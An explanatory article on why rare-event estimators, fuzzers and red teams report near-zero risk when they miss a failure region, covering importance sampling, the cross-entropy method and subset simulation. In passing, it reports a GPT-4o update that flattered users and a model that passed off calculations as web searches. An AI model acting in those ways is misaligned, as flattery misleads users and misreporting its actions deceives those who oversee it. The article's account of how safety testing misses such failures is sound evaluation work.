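# Why rare-event estimators, fuzzers and red teams report near-zero risk when they miss a failure region

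## How failure probabilities are estimated and what a missed region is

Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics and engineering that deals with failures too infrequent to count directly, such as a bridge collapsing under load, a program crashing on an odd input, or a language model giving dangerous advice. Engineers pick some inputs, run the system on them, and infer how often it will fail in use. Fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) begin the same way, but are usually meant to find examples of failures more than to estimate a rate. All of these methods depend on which inputs someone tries. If the tests miss the inputs that cause failures, the estimate can be close to zero with a narrow error bar even if the system fails often.

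The outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 is a simple example of this. In February, its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows machines for attacks, had gained a new detection feature. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the automated tests were a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard (a pattern that matches anything) in the 21st field, so none of them made the sensor read the missing value. These tests and a stress test passed, and the first several updates sent to customers worked. On July 19 an update put a non-wildcard pattern in field 21, the sensor read past the end of its data, and the machines crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives the number of affected devices as 8.5 million.

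CrowdStrike's report gives no failure probability from before the crash. Passing tests served in its place. Estimating a probability from test results takes more care, and the first step is to define what the probability refers to.

### The failure probability

Write $f(x)$ for the probability density of an input $x$ in real use. This is the operating distribution: the loads a bridge will really carry, or the queries that users will really type. Write $F$ for the set of inputs on which the system fails. The failure probability is the share of real use that falls in $F$:

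$$p = \int \mathbf{1}[x \in F]\, f(x)\, dx$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x \in F]$ is 1 when $x$ makes the system fail and 0 otherwise. $F$ may consist of several separate failure regions, and $p$ is the sum of their probabilities.

A system's $p$ depends on $f$, even when its faults stay the same. Intel's first Pentium processors, on sale from 1993, lacked five needed entries in a lookup table for division and occasionally returned a slightly wrong quotient. Intel estimated that this would happen once in 9 billion divisions, assuming that every 64-bit pattern was equally likely in both operands. IBM Research (1994) objected that spreadsheets add, subtract and divide prices, and that the results (4.1 − 1.1, for instance) have the bit patterns that trigger the error more often than random operands would. IBM simulated that kind of arithmetic and found an error rate of about one in 100 million,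 some ninety times Intel's figure. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, divided small whole numbers after lowering them by a millionth, and got a relative error of at least one in a million about once every 400 divisions.

Probably none of these rates is the $p$ of a typical user. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated an error every 24 days, against Intel's 27,000 years, but the gap comes more from a different guess about workload (4.2 million divisions a day instead of 1,000) than from the choice of operands. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry, mostly supports Intel's position and identifies only one person who seems to have noticed the bug in real work. Still, the same fault gave rates from one in 9 billion to one in 400 depending only on the inputs.

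### Counting failures

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ inputs independently from the operating distribution, run the system on each, and divide the number of failures $k$ by $n$. This is plain Monte Carlo. Each draw fails with probability $p$, so the estimate $\hat p = k/n$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Its relative error, the standard error divided by the estimate, is then about

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

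Precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed, which is $np$ on average. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about $100/p$ draws. *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial for the statistics library PyApprox, gives this as 100,000 draws for $p = 10^{-3}$ and 100 million for $p = 10^{-6}$.

The formula breaks down when a campaign produces no failures. Because $p$ is unknown, people in practice substitute $\hat p$, which is zero when $k = 0$. The standard error is then zero too, so the result is 0 ± 0 whether the campaign ran ten tests or ten million.

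A better approach is to ask which values of $p$ would make a clean run surprising. All $n$ draws pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Set that equal to 0.05 and take logarithms: $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ independent draws produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability $p$ is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. If $p$ were larger than this, $n$ draws would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

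If a service handles a million queries a day and has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is $p = 0.001$, which would mean 1,000 failures a day. A service with that failure rate would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty.

The rule assumes that the draws are independent, so rerunning CrowdStrike's 12 fixed cases on every build would not have tightened the bound. It also assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says the first question to ask of any trial that reports zero events is how thorough its methods for detecting them were. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter and agree with users to an uncomfortable degree, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*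 (2025) explains that a trial on a small group of real users had looked good. The trial used real queries but had no adequate measure of flattery, so drawing the inputs differently wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### When the tests come from another distribution

The assumption that fails most often is the one about where the inputs come from. Suppose the tests come from some other distribution $q$. Then $n$ clean tests show that the failure probability *under $q$* is at most about $3/n$. They put no limit on $p$ unless something is known about how $q$ and $f$ compare on the failing inputs. (A campaign that takes a known share of its tests from the operating distribution does keep a weaker limit.)

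Suppose the service fails on every query that mixes two alphabets, and 1 in 1,000 real queries does. The testers write their own queries, and only one in a million of those mixes alphabets. If they run 30,000 tests, they have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three, misapplied to a clean run, then gives an upper limit of 0.0001 on the failure probability, or 100 failures a day at a million queries a day. The service actually fails 1,000 times a day. More clean tests of the same kind would lower the claimed limit without changing the real failure rate. If the testers had drawn their 30,000 queries from real traffic, they would have seen about 30 failures.

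In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared how OpenAI's models did on its standard test prompts with how they later behaved in ChatGPT. The prompts were deliberately hard, taken from past conversations in which a model had misbehaved. For extremist content, the tests found 0.0% unsafe answers in four successive models. In real traffic, the rate over the same four releases was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000 answers. A fixed prompt set could not be expected to measure rates this low, but the test result stayed at zero even when the real rate rose roughly eighteenfold.

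The operating distribution can also change after testing ends. CrowdStrike's early updates ran in real use without failures because they all had a wildcard in field 21. The July 19 update was the first to put anything else there.

### Why testers steer, and three ways to see nothing

Testers draw from distributions other than the operating distribution because testing under operating conditions can take too long when failures are rare. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, put the human accident rate that self-driving cars have to beat at around 1.5 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 200 million miles without an accident to show that it matches that rate.

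Testers steer their sampling towards the failures. In PyApprox's demonstration, the input is a standard normal variable and any value above 2 is a failure. Of 120 ordinary draws, one failed. After the centre of the sampling distribution was moved from 0 to 2.5, most of 120 draws failed. To undo the shift, the tutorial then weights each draw by its density in real use divided by its density in the tests. This method can save orders of magnitude of work, but a person or an algorithm must first decide where failures are likely to be. Arief and colleagues warn that finding more failures does not by itself give a better estimate.

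Here, a sampler is any procedure that chooses test inputs, such as a random generator, a fuzzer or a red team. There can be quite different reasons why a sampler finds no failures in a system that has them.

A test may find no failures because it drew too few samples from the operating distribution. If 1 query in 1,000 breaks a service, a test of 300 real queries will still find no failures 74% of the time. That result isn't misleading if the testers also report the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about $3/300$, or 1%, and so is above the true rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method with a similar limit. The method replays recent conversations with a new model, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million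 conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

An audit may also miss a misbehaviour that appears only once in its sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 answers, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions raise the detection threshold from the rule of three's 1 in 230,000 to about 1 in 35,000, or from 3 expected occurrences in the sample to 20. Samples that match live use are also hard to obtain. The same method forecast that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as web searches 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to differences between the replay and live environments.

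A missed region is a failure region that the sampler could have reached but didn't in this run. The mixed-alphabet queries are an example. The testers' steered sampler produces them once in a million tests, so it needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting one. Without steering, it would need about 3,000.

An excluded region is a failure region that the sampler has zero probability of reaching. CrowdStrike's 12 test cases would never have put a real pattern in field 21, however many times they ran. Pratt describes how engineers create such exclusions without noticing. If they believe a table entry is unreachable, they write no test that reaches it, so a hand-made test suite tends to skip exactly the entries that somebody wrongly believed unreachable.

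Whether a region is missed or excluded depends on the sampler as well as the system. A test suite built on that belief excluded the Pentium's bad entries, but a generator of random divisions could reach them. Pratt equates 9 billion divisions with 75 minutes of division time, so under four hours of random division, with the answers checked, would have given a 95% chance of catching the error.

### Searching for a failure and estimating how often it happens

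A fuzzer or red team can use any method to find a failure. One failing input is enough, and they don't need to know how probable it is in real use. Estimating the failure probability $p$ requires knowing that probability for every input counted. So the share of a search's attempts that succeed is not an estimate of $p$, and a search that finds no failures does not put a limit on $p$.

The failure rate on hard test prompts can be far from the rate in real use. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 24.1% of OpenAI's hard prompts on harassment, some 750 times the rate of 0.03% in real traffic. On extremism, the hard prompts produced no unsafe answers, although the real rate was above zero. They also predicted trends poorly. Of 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts got the direction right in 7, while replayed real traffic got it right in 12. Three of the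 hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where their rate stayed at zero. Hard prompts are still useful for finding failures, and Williams and colleagues still want to use them to stress-test a model in situations that ordinary traffic almost never produces.

### Unbiased, and nearly always too low

Weighting is meant to let testers steer the sampling and still estimate $p$. With correct weights the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible runs equals $p$, but people find this more reassuring than they should.

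If the service also breaks on malformed dates, which occur in 10 real queries per million, the true $p$ rises to 0.00101, or 1,010 failures a day. The testers know about this second fault and build a sampler that puts a malformed date in half of its queries and, as before, mixes alphabets in one query per million. Each date failure gets the weight 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. A mixed-alphabet failure, if one came up, would get the weight 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000.

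Now run 3,000 tests. In 99.7% of runs no mixed-alphabet query appears, and the estimate comes out near 0.00001, or ten failures a day. In the other 0.3% one does appear, and the estimate jumps to about 1,000/3,000, a failure probability of 33%. The average over all runs is

$$0.997 \times 0.00001 + 0.003 \times 0.333 \approx 0.00101$$

which is right. But no single run gives an answer anywhere near it. Almost every run is too low by a factor of 100, and a few absurdly high ones make up the difference. Whoever got one of those would probably go looking for a bug in the test code.

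According to PyApprox, the estimate is unbiased only if the sampler gives positive probability to every failing input that can occur in use. If the sampler never mixes alphabets, it excludes the failure region, so the rare runs with high estimates no longer occur and the average estimate drops to 0.00001.

Arief and colleagues prove that this happens with a normally distributed input and a system that fails in both tails, above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, when the sampler is centred on $\gamma$. Unless the number of draws grows exponentially as the failures get rarer, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper tail alone, and the measured scatter stays modest. When $k$ is less than 1, the lower tail is more probable than the upper, so the estimate leaves out most of $p$.

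An underestimate is silent when the estimate is far below the true failure probability but the run's own error measures look good. The 300 honest queries found no failures, so their estimate of zero was too low, but it wasn't a silent underestimate because the upper limit was above the true probability. The steered run of 3,000 tests did produce a silent underestimate. Its relative error was 1.8%, which gives a 95% interval of about 9.6 to 10.4 failures a day, but the service fails 1,010 times a day. Increasing the run to 30,000 tests cuts the relative error to 0.6%, but 97% of runs that size still miss the failure region.

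The error formula uses the scatter among the queries the sampler drew, so a query it never drew has no effect on the result. If an engineer repairs the mixed-alphabet fault and repeats the 3,000 tests with the same random seed, then in 997 runs out of 1,000 every output is the same as before the repair, and so is every statistic computed from the outputs.

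## Importance sampling that targets only some failure regions

The testers of the query service knew about only one of the two faults, so their sampler targeted only that one. An engineer can make the same mistake even after correctly locating a real failure and centring the sampler on it by a standard rule. The mistake is easiest to follow when the input is a single number.

### The estimator step by step

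Take a cladding panel on the side of a building. Let $x$ be the wind pressure on it, measured in standard deviations from the average, positive when the wind pushes the panel in and negative when it sucks the panel out. In real use $x$ follows the standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$. An importance sampler draws from a different distribution with density $q$, the proposal distribution, and proceeds as follows:

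1. Draw $n$ inputs from $q$ and run the system on each.
2. Record a 0 for every draw that passes.
3. For every draw that fails, record its weight $w(x) = f(x)/q(x)$.
4. Average all $n$ recorded values, zeros included.

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \in F]\, w(x_i)$$

These are the same weights as in the query example. They undo the steering because $q$ cancels out on average:

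$$\int \mathbf{1}[x \in F]\, \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx = \int \mathbf{1}[x \in F]\, f(x)\, dx = p$$

The relative error comes from the same $n$ values: their standard deviation, divided by $\sqrt n$ and by their mean.

In theory, a perfect proposal draws only failing inputs, in the proportions in which they occur in real use. Its density on $F$ is $f(x)/p$, so every weight equals $p$ and a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build it without already knowing $p$, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

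### A panel that fails in two directions

Suppose the panel breaks when the pressure is 4 or more, or when suction brings it to −3 or less. The engineer knows only about the inward failure, and draws from $N(4,1)$, a normal curve of the same width centred on 4. The weight of a draw $x$ is $e^{8-4x}$, which is 0.00034 at $x=4$ and 0.000006 at $x=5$.

Of 10,000 draws, about 5,000 break the panel. The average of all the recorded values is about 0.0000317, with a relative error of 2.1% and a 95% interval from 0.0000304 to 0.0000330. This accurately estimates the probability that the wind pushes the panel in too far, but it leaves out suction, which breaks the panel with probability 0.00135. The true $p$ is 0.00138, so the estimate is 44 times too low.

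A draw from $N(4,1)$ lands at −3 or below, at least seven standard deviations under its mean, with probability about $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$. This happens in about one in 78 million runs of 10,000 draws. The weight at −3 is $e^{20}$, or 490 million, and it averages about a billion over the suction region. One such draw would raise the estimate to roughly 100,000, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Averaged over 78 million runs, that estimate contributes the missing 0.0013 or so, which makes the estimator unbiased.

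The engineer would have done better without importance sampling. Ten thousand draws from $N(0,1)$ would have produced about 14 failures, nearly all by suction, and an estimate with a relative error of 27%.

The panel is a case of the two-tailed theorem from Arief and colleagues, with limits at $\gamma = 4$ and $-k\gamma = -3$, so $k = 0.75$. They also show that, for any $k$ between 0 and 3, the estimator's true variance relative to $p^2$ grows exponentially with $\gamma$. For the panel, the true standard error of a 10,000-draw run is about 27, or 20,000 times $p$. Nearly all of that error comes from the one run in 78 million.

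The relative error measured in an ordinary run depends on the mean of the squared values divided by the square of their mean. With high probability, this ratio grows only in proportion to $\gamma$. For the panel it is about 5.5, so the measured relative error is $\sqrt{(5.5-1)/10{,}000} \approx 2.1\%$, about a million times smaller than the true one.

### Why every significant design point belongs in the proposal

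Once the suction failure is known, the panel estimate is easy to fix by drawing half the inputs from $N(4,1)$ and half from $N(-3,1)$, and computing each weight with the density of the whole mixture. The weight at −3 drops from 490 million to 0.022, and ten thousand draws give an estimate near 0.00138 with a relative error of 2.7%. The earlier, wrong estimate had a slightly smaller relative error, so choosing between the two runs by relative error would favor the wrong one.

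With many inputs it is less obvious how many centres the mixture needs. The usual place to start is the design point, the most probable failing input in a failure region. For independent standard normal inputs, this is the failing point closest to the origin. Call it $a$ and centre the proposal there. The weight is then

$$w(x) = e^{-|a|^2/2}\; e^{-a\cdot(x-a)}$$

Consider the plane through $a$ perpendicular to the line from the origin to $a$. On the side away from the origin, $a\cdot(x-a)$ is positive, so no weight exceeds $e^{-|a|^2/2}$, the weight at $a$. On the origin's side, $a\cdot(x-a)$ is negative, and the weights grow exponentially with distance from the plane. A failing input on that side can make the estimate unreliable because the sampler seldom produces it, and its weight is enormous when it does.

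The remedy is to find the most probable failing input still on the near side and add it as a second centre with its own plane. The process continues until every failing input lies beyond at least one plane. In rare-event theory, the resulting centres are called the dominating points. For the panel, they are 4 and −3. Their number need not match the number of separate failure regions. If a system with two inputs fails everywhere outside a square centred on the origin, it has one connected failure region but four dominating points, one per side.

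A mixture over all the dominating points prevents very large weights everywhere in $F$. Arief and colleagues prove, under conditions that include thin-tailed inputs, that the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy then grows only as a power of $\log(1/p)$, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs a number proportional to $1/p$. This guarantee holds for any fixed, nonzero shares, but it can fail if the mixture leaves out a dominating point.

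### How the cross-entropy method can lose a region

Often the system is a black box, meaning engineers can run it on any input but can't work out from its design where it fails. The cross-entropy method is a popular way to choose the proposal automatically. It needs a family of candidate proposals, such as normal curves with an adjustable centre, and a score for how close each run came to failing. It draws inputs from the operating distribution, keeps the highest-scoring draws, say the top tenth, and fits the family to them, weighted to reflect real use. It then draws from the fitted curve and repeats the process, raising the score threshold until it reaches actual failure. The fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, from the perfect proposal to the family. For normal curves of fixed width, this means moving the centre to the weighted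 average of the kept draws.

This works when the score rises steadily towards every failure. Suppose the panel bends more and more as the wind pushes it in, so that the score is $x$, but the clips holding it against suction let go without warning at −3. In a first round of 1,000 draws, the top 100 are almost all above 1.3. On average, 1.35 of the 1,000 draws are suction failures, too few to affect the fit much, and the centre moves to about 1.7. The chance that a draw reaches the suction region drops from 1 in 740 to about 1 in a million. The second round moves the centre to about 3.3 and the third to 4.2, where the chance is about 1 in 4 trillion. The final estimate is again about 0.00003.

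The method was most likely to find the suction failure in its first round, before it adapted. In about three runs out of four, that round contains at least one real suction failure, which an engineer who kept the log could find. The standard final estimate uses only draws from the last proposal, so that failure doesn't affect it.

Importance sampling can also miss failures when the family of sampling distributions is too simple. Suppose the score does give warning in both directions. The best-fitting normal curve of fixed width is centered at the average failing input, about −3.1, and almost never produces an inward failure. This has little effect on the panel's estimate, because inward failures make up only 2% of $p$. If both kinds of failure were equally likely, a curve with one narrow peak could be centered on one kind and miss half of $p$, or be centered between them and rarely produce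 either. More data would not help, because no member of the family fits both.

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, a shorter version of the same work, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore require a family of sampling distributions rich enough to represent all of the dominating points, and a fit that converges to them. A curve with two peaks meets only the first requirement. If the early rounds contain no suction failure, as happens in about a quarter of runs on the panel whose clips give no warning, there are no data for fitting the extra peak.

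### Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples

Statisticians knew about the danger of targeting only some failure regions long before black-box methods became common. Large deviations theory describes how fast the probability of an outcome shrinks as the outcome becomes more extreme, and it identifies the most likely way for that outcome to happen. A guiding principle in the field was to centre the proposal distribution on this most likely way, which is provably close to optimal in many problems.

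Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed problems in which the principle fails. In some, the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator as the event gets rarer. In others, the variance rises and can be infinite. In all of these problems, the rare event can happen in more than one way. Glasserman and Wang's repaired estimators give explicit weight to the less likely ways, which the usual approximation drops.

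The panel shows how variance can rise as failures become rarer. Moving its limits from 4 and −3 to 5 and −3.75, and the proposal to $N(5,1)$, makes failures about 15 times rarer but raises the true standard deviation of a single recorded value from about 2,700 to about 250,000.

Mixtures of shifted proposals became the standard solution. Chan and Lai (2007) addressed the counterexamples in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* and proved that certain mixtures are asymptotically optimal for estimating the probability of exceeding a threshold. But the proposals have to be shifted to the right points, and for a complicated system someone first has to find all of those points.

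### When missing a design point does little harm

Finding all the dominating points can take a very long time. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, tried it on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They added random noise to each of an image's 784 pixels and asked how often the network would then misread the digit. Their search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and they stopped it without knowing how many remained.

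Bai and colleagues argue that the search is often unnecessary. All four also worked on the theorem behind the panel example, so they accept the mathematics but disagree with using variance as the criterion. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, call relative variance the most common measure of an importance sampler's accuracy, and note that proposals which control it are hard to construct in practice. Bai and colleagues object that a small variance is sufficient for an accurate estimate but isn't necessary, since the variance may be huge only because of draws so improbable that no realistic run will contain one.

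The panel supports them if the engineer centres the proposal on the suction failure instead. The table compares three proposals with 10,000 draws each.

| Centre of the proposal | Typical estimate | Relative error measured in the run | True relative error, over all possible runs | Share of $p$ left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0000317 | 2.1% | 2,000,000% | 98% |
| −3 | 0.00135 | 1.8% | 26,000% | 2% |
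| Half at 4, half at −3 | 0.00138 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |

By the variance criterion, the proposal centred on −3 is hopeless. In practice it gives nearly the right answer almost every time.

Bai and colleagues therefore propose to measure accuracy directly. They call an estimator probabilistically efficient if, with a moderate number of draws, it lands close to $p$ with high probability. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the failures that the proposal targets and $p_2$ the probability of the rest. Let $q_2$ be the chance that one draw from the proposal lands among the rest, and $v$ the variance of one recorded value, counting only the targeted failures, divided by $p_1^2$. They prove that, except with probability $\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by no more than this fraction of $p$:

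$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n(\varepsilon - n q_2)}} + \frac{p_2}{p}$$

The first term covers sampling noise, and the second is the share of $p$ that the proposal misses. For the panel with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 10% (8% + 2%) for a proposal centred on −3 and about 108% (10% + 98%) for one centred on 4, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The two cases differ in $p_2/p$, the missed region's share of the failure probability, but not in $q_2$, because either single-centre proposal has the same 1-in-780-billion chance per draw of landing in the other region. A tiny $q_2$ helps in this theorem because no extremely large weight will distort the estimate, but in the worked example it keeps the mistake hidden.

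Bai and colleagues show that, in the usual thin-tailed problems, $p_2/p$ shrinks to zero as failures get rarer if the proposal targets the most probable dominating point, or all such points when several tie. They reran one of Glasserman and Wang's examples, which estimates the probability that the average of $m$ random terms is above 1.5 or below −1.5. With $m = 30$ and 10,000 draws, a sampler aimed only at the upper side and one aimed at both sides each gave 0.000016. The lower side held about two millionths of the failure probability, and the one-sided sampler never landed there in 10 million draws.

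For the digit reader, estimates from one dominating point and from as many as 41 were nearly identical, and they agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever that was feasible. About a fifth of the failure probability lay on the near side of the first point's plane, but draws centred on that point hit failures there about 90 times in 10,000. A sampler can still find the failures around a design point left out of its proposal if they are close enough to a point that it does target.

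At three of the four noise levels tested, nominal 95% intervals from the single-point sampler contained the true value in only 87% to 89% of repeated runs. With 100 points, the intervals contained it in 93% to 96% of runs at all four levels.

Bai and colleagues also define a weaker standard, which requires only the right order of magnitude. Their example is a ten-step random walk that fails if it strays too far in either direction. The two directions are equally likely, and a sampler aimed at only one of them estimated the failure probability at 0.000318 ± 0.000018, when the true value was 0.000645. Whether an error of a factor of two is acceptable depends on the decision, but the interval is not a 95% interval for $p$.

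They also warn of a more troubling case, one that meets the stronger standard. Suppose failures lie above 4 or below −4.04, and the sampler targets 4, the more probable design point. In theory, the lower region's share of $p$ becomes negligible as both limits move out in proportion. At these limits, however, its share is still 46%, and a run of 1,000 draws will essentially never hit it. If the ratio between the limits stays the same, the share does not fall to 1% until $p$ is around $10^{-101}$. No engineer will need to estimate a probability that small, so the limit theorem is no help for this system.

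Taking more draws cannot settle the matter either, because the guarantee holds only while the sample is too small to hit the missed region. Bai and colleagues call for new diagnostics and consider it safer to include all dominating points where feasible. Arief and colleagues instead aim for an upper bound on $p$. The shortcut also assumes that the engineer has found the most probable design point. The search could guarantee this for the digit reader, because the network's equations were fully known and an optimiser could search all of them. On a black box, a search that starts on the inward side of the panel may stop at 4.

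## Design-point search and subset simulation in structural reliability

Structural engineers have searched for design points for about fifty years, because a computer model of a building is usually too slow to run millions of times. They describe a system by its limit state function $g$, which is positive for every input the system survives and zero or negative for every input that breaks it. If the cladding panel's $g$ falls steadily as $x$ approaches either limit, then $g(x) = \min(4-x,\; x+3)$, the distance to the nearer limit.

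### Finding the nearest failing point

The first-order reliability method (FORM) reduces the whole calculation to one distance. Engineers first convert the inputs, whatever their real distributions, into independent standard normal variables $u_1, u_2, \dots$. The design point is then the failing input nearest the origin. Let $\beta$ be its distance. FORM treats everything beyond the plane through the design point, at right angles to the line from the origin, as failing. Along that line the input is a single standard normal variable, so the probability beyond the plane is

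$$p \approx \Phi(-\beta)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A distance of 4 gives 0.000032, and a distance of 5 gives 0.00000029. A second-order version (SORM) corrects for the curvature of the failure boundary. According to Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010), in *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis*, FORM often needs only 10 to 100 evaluations of $g$, and the cost barely depends on how small $p$ is.

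The search for the design point usually uses the gradient of $g$. In a common version, the optimiser fits a plane to $g$ at the current input, moves to the point nearest the origin where that plane reaches zero, and repeats until it stops moving. It can stop at any point that is closer to the origin than its failing neighbours, even if a much closer failing point exists elsewhere.

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, gives a function of two inputs that shows how much depends on the start. (He built it to test subset simulation, which comes next, but it works here too.) Think of a frame under two loads, which fails when $u_1$ reaches 4 or $u_2$ reaches 5. Its limit state function is $\min(g_1, g_2)$, where

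$$g_1 = \begin{cases} 0.85 - 0.1u_1 & u_1 \le 3.5\\ 4 - u_1 & u_1 > 3.5\end{cases} \qquad g_2 = \begin{cases} 2.3 - u_2 & u_2 \le 2\\ 0.5 - 0.1u_2 & u_2 > 2\end{cases}$$

The true $p$ is about 0.000032, and $u_1$ accounts for 99% of it.

A search that starts at the origin uses the slope of $g_1$ to jump to $u_1 = 8.5$, where the slope is steeper, and then jumps back to $u_1 = 4$. FORM then gives the right answer to within 1%. A search that starts at $u_1 = 0$, $u_2 = 1.8$ uses the slope of $g_2$ instead, jumps to $u_2 = 2.3$ and then to $u_2 = 5$, and stops. FORM then gives 0.00000029, about 110 times too low. Both searches converge in a handful of evaluations, and plain FORM has no error bar that might warn the user.

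### Searching for further design points

The usual precaution is to repeat the search from several random starting points, as *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) describes. How well this works depends on $g$. When the panel gives warning before both kinds of failure, any search that starts below 0.5 leads to the suction failure at −3. About 69% of random starts are below 0.5, so five searches all miss it only about 3 times in 1,000. But if the clips fail without warning, every search from a safe input leads to 4. A restart then finds the suction failures only if it starts among them, which is a 1 in 740 chance.

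Der Kiureghian and Dakessian proposed a more deliberate method in 1998. After each search, they add a smooth bulge to $g$ around the design point just found, which pushes the failure boundary there away from the origin. The next search runs on the altered function, so it has to settle elsewhere. Once they have several design points, they make a FORM or SORM approximation at each and combine the results. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) note in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* that the method needs the slopes of $g$, which a black box doesn't provide. A bulge at 4 also wouldn't create a slope towards the panel's clips, so the search could still miss them.

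Real structures can have several important design points. In *Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points* (1999), Au, Papadimitriou and Beck studied structures fitted with a tuned mass damper, a heavy weight that swings against the structure's motion. They found that more than one design point contributed significantly to the failure probability. Rackwitz, in a 2001 review that Breitung quotes, wrote that the hardest part is usually "to know whether such a problem exists at all".

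### Subset simulation

Au and Beck published subset simulation in 2001. It needs neither slopes nor design points, only the value of $g$ at whatever inputs the algorithm chooses, and it became one of the most widely used methods in the field. The idea is to replace one rare event by a chain of fairly common ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_L$ are larger sets nested around the failure set $F$, each inside the one before, then

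$$p = P(F_1)\; P(F_2 \mid F_1)\; \cdots\; P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})\; P(F \mid F_L)$$

Each factor can be around 0.1, which a few hundred draws can estimate. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, sets out the algorithm:

1. Draw $n$ inputs from the operating distribution and compute $g$ for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest $g$, the ones closest to failure. These are the seeds. The cut-off between them and the rest defines $F_1$.
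3. Start a Markov chain at each seed: a sequence of ten inputs, counting the seed, in which each new input is a random change to the previous one. For each coordinate, propose a nearby value and accept it with a probability that keeps the chain true to the operating distribution. If the resulting input lies outside $F_1$, reject it and count the old input again.
4. The chains together supply $n$ new inputs inside $F_1$. Keep the tenth closest to failure as seeds for $F_2$, and continue.
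5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current inputs fail.

If this takes $L$ levels and $n_F$ of the last $n$ inputs fail, the estimate is

$$\hat p = 0.1^L \times \frac{n_F}{n}$$

Zuev tested subset simulation on a problem where failure means that the sum of two inputs exceeds 9, which has a probability of one in 10 billion. With 9,100 evaluations, the estimate was 1.58 in 10 billion. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a trillion evaluations for a relative error of 10%. Subset simulation also stayed accurate for very small probabilities in a similar problem with 1,000 inputs.

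Other fields use subset simulation under other names. *Subset sampling method*, a page in the manual for the statistics library OpenTURNS, traces it to splitting, a 1951 technique for neutron physics. The page also counts multilevel splitting (1999) and adaptive multilevel splitting (2007) as versions of the same method, so the weakness described below also applies outside structural engineering.

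On the panel whose clips fail without warning, subset simulation with 1,000 inputs per level does better than the cross-entropy method, which moved away from any suction failure in its first round. Subset simulation ranks a suction failure first, because it has already failed, and starts a chain from it. Two levels later, that chain's descendants make up a tenth of the sample. The final estimate is roughly 0.001 times the number of suction failures in the first round, compared with a true value of 0.00138. The quarter of runs with no suction failure in the first round still give estimates near 0.00003.

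### The error it reports

Because the inputs within a chain resemble each other, they carry less information than independent draws. For the factor $P_k$, the relative error (reliability engineers call it the coefficient of variation) is

$$\delta_k = \sqrt{\frac{1-P_k}{nP_k}\,(1+\gamma_k)}$$

where $\gamma_k$ measures the correlation within chains and is zero for the independent draws of the first round. The usual figure for the whole estimate is $\delta = \sqrt{\sum \delta_k^2}$. This treats the factors as independent, which they are not, since each level grows out of the last. OpenTURNS describes it as a lower bound that often comes close in practice, and also gives an upper bound for factors that are fully correlated.

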